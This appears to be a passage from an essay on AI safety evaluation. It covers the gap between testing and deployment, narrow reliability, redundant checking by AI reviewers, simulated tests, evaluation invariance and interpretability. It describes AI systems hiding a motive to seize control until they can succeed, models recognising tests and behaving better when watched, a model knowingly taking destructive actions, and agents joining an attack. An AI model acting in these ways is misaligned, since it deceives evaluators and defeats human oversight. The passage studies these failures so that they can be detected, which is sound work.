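Byrnes argues that developers will face a large jump between testing and use however gradually AI improves. He rejects the objection that gradual progress would let them avoid the jump by correcting each fault while it is minor. He imagines millions of systems with the ability of a great mathematician, thinking far faster than people, learning for the equivalent of centuries and coordinating with one another. No safe test environment could reproduce that world.

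Gradual progress in AI helps if milder failures of the same kind come before catastrophic ones. The attack on Hugging Face was harmful but recoverable, and OpenAI responded by strengthening its isolation and monitoring. Reactor operators can also approach a dangerous threshold safely in small steps, because the neutron count rises in a known way before they reach it.

But small steps give no protection if no milder failure comes first. An AI system that wanted to take control, but judged that it could not yet succeed, would have a reason to behave well until it could. The developers would record a long series of passes, like the physicists testing ever larger bombs. The value of gradual progress therefore depends on whether a dangerous motive would lead to misconduct early, in actions small enough to correct. The incidents of 2026 show that some misconduct appears early, but they cannot show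 that all of it does.

### Claiming less

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested aiming for high reliability on much narrower tasks. For example, developers might show that a language model resists certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time in a single response. This alone would not make a large AI system safe, but vehicle engineers do not solve every problem of road traffic either.

Byrnes compares the proposal to a plan for a car that works on a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres per hour. The same car may fail on a fast road in cold rain. He distinguishes *reliability*, which means doing a specific thing in a specific situation, from *robustness*, which means continuing to do it when the situation changes. In his view, language models are much better at reliability, and he points out that users can still trick all of them after years of work to prevent it.

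Even without a change of conditions, a narrow claim may not cover a long task. A system that takes 10,000 steps, each with an independent 99.99% chance of being safe, gets through all of them safely with a probability of

0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

The narrow approach is more convincing when developers restrict the system to the conditions they tested. Another commenter gives the example of an AI system that only produces mathematical proofs, which people can check and which affect little else until someone uses them. The service load then stays within the tested range, so nobody has to extrapolate. Byrnes objects that companies have an enormous incentive to build AI that can run businesses by itself for years, and a developer who makes only a restricted system gives up that market.

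A third commenter proposed redundancy. If 99.9% of AI agents are trustworthy, developers could have them check one another, as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Suppose three reviewers each miss a dangerous action 1% of the time. All three would miss it once in a million times if their errors were independent, but the rate could stay near 1% if they were copies of one model with the same blind spot. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which is a reason not to assume that agents fail independently.

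### Making tests match ordinary use

To keep a model from recognizing a test, evaluators can try to make the test indistinguishable from real work. OpenAI simulates coding work by replaying real tasks, much as Williams and colleagues replayed conversations, while another AI model imitates the software tools' responses. To check how realistic this was, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated with GPT-6 Astra, and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. It would have chosen a perfect simulation 50% of the time, so this one was fairly convincing.

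However, the judge was the older model, and Astra may notice flaws that Sol does not. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original transcripts. OpenAI gives this comparison less weight because several models had produced the originals. It repeated its comparison of Astra and Sol using only tasks where neither mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct, so its better result did not come from the runs in which it voiced suspicion, though it could have suspected a test without writing so.

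According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Even when a simulation is based on real conversations, inconsistent tool responses can reveal that it is a simulation. Evaluators therefore have to keep improving their simulations just to make them as convincing as before.

Better simulation also cannot reproduce situations that have never happened. OpenAI can simulate ordinary coding work because it has records of it, but no one has records of an AI system with a real opportunity to take permanent control. Evaluators would have to invent such an opportunity, and a capable model might find it implausible.

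Another approach is to aim for a model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, which cheema calls *evaluation invariance*. Anthropic's document on how it wants Claude to behave encourages this by advising the model to act as if the consequences may be real. Evaluators can measure invariance by telling a model that it is in a test and comparing its behaviour with and without that information, as peralice did. If the behaviour is the same, the announcement made no difference on those tasks, but that doesn't show whether the model would behave the same with far more at stake.

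### Reading internal states as strain gauges

*Interpretability*, the study of a model's internal computations, might let evaluators see warning signs before a failure, as strain gauges do for bridge testers. Researchers look for patterns in a model's internal numbers that accompany an idea, such as "this is a test", then check for those patterns in new situations. They can also suppress a pattern and see how the model's behaviour changes.

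Such readings can reveal what behaviour alone does not. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. Internal readings indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them. An evaluator who saw only the actions might have attributed them to carelessness, which calls for a different remedy.

Suppressing a pattern inside a model gives evidence about how that pattern affects behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model misbehaved modestly more often, and in particular was more willing to assist with misuse, when researchers suppressed its internal signs of evaluation awareness. One explanation is that the model behaves worse when it does not detect a test. Anthropic offers another: the model recognises misuse partly by checking whether a request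 is a test, so suppressing evaluation awareness also weakens a normal defence. If so, the model might be safer in ordinary use than the experiment suggests. Anthropic said that evaluation awareness seemed to have only modest effects on the behaviour of the later Claude Opus 4.8, but that the trend was worth watching.

Bridge testers can rely on strain readings because researchers have loaded similar beams until they collapsed. None of these AI results provides a comparable way to predict a model's later behavior from an internal reading. Anthropic's score for Mythos 5.2 relates the model's awareness of a test to a choice it makes in the same transcript. The experiment on Opus 4.6 found an average effect of changing an internal state, but did not identify a level of that state at which serious misconduct becomes likely.

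Researchers could look for such a law by measuring the internal states of many models during tests, recording how often each model later cheated or exceeded its authority in use, and checking whether the measurements predicted the behaviour of models not used to find the pattern. Cheating is common enough to make this practical. But using the law to predict an attempt to seize control would again mean extrapolating from minor misconduct to serious misconduct. Internal measurements might predict serious misconduct more reliably than behaviour does if the same internal states drive both kinds, but nobody has shown that they do.

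Training could also break the relationship between a model's internal readings and its behavior after researchers had found it. If developers trained a model until its readings looked safe, they might change the readings without changing the behavior, for the same reason that training against bait tests can hide failures. The readings would therefore be most reliable for models whose developers had never used them in training.
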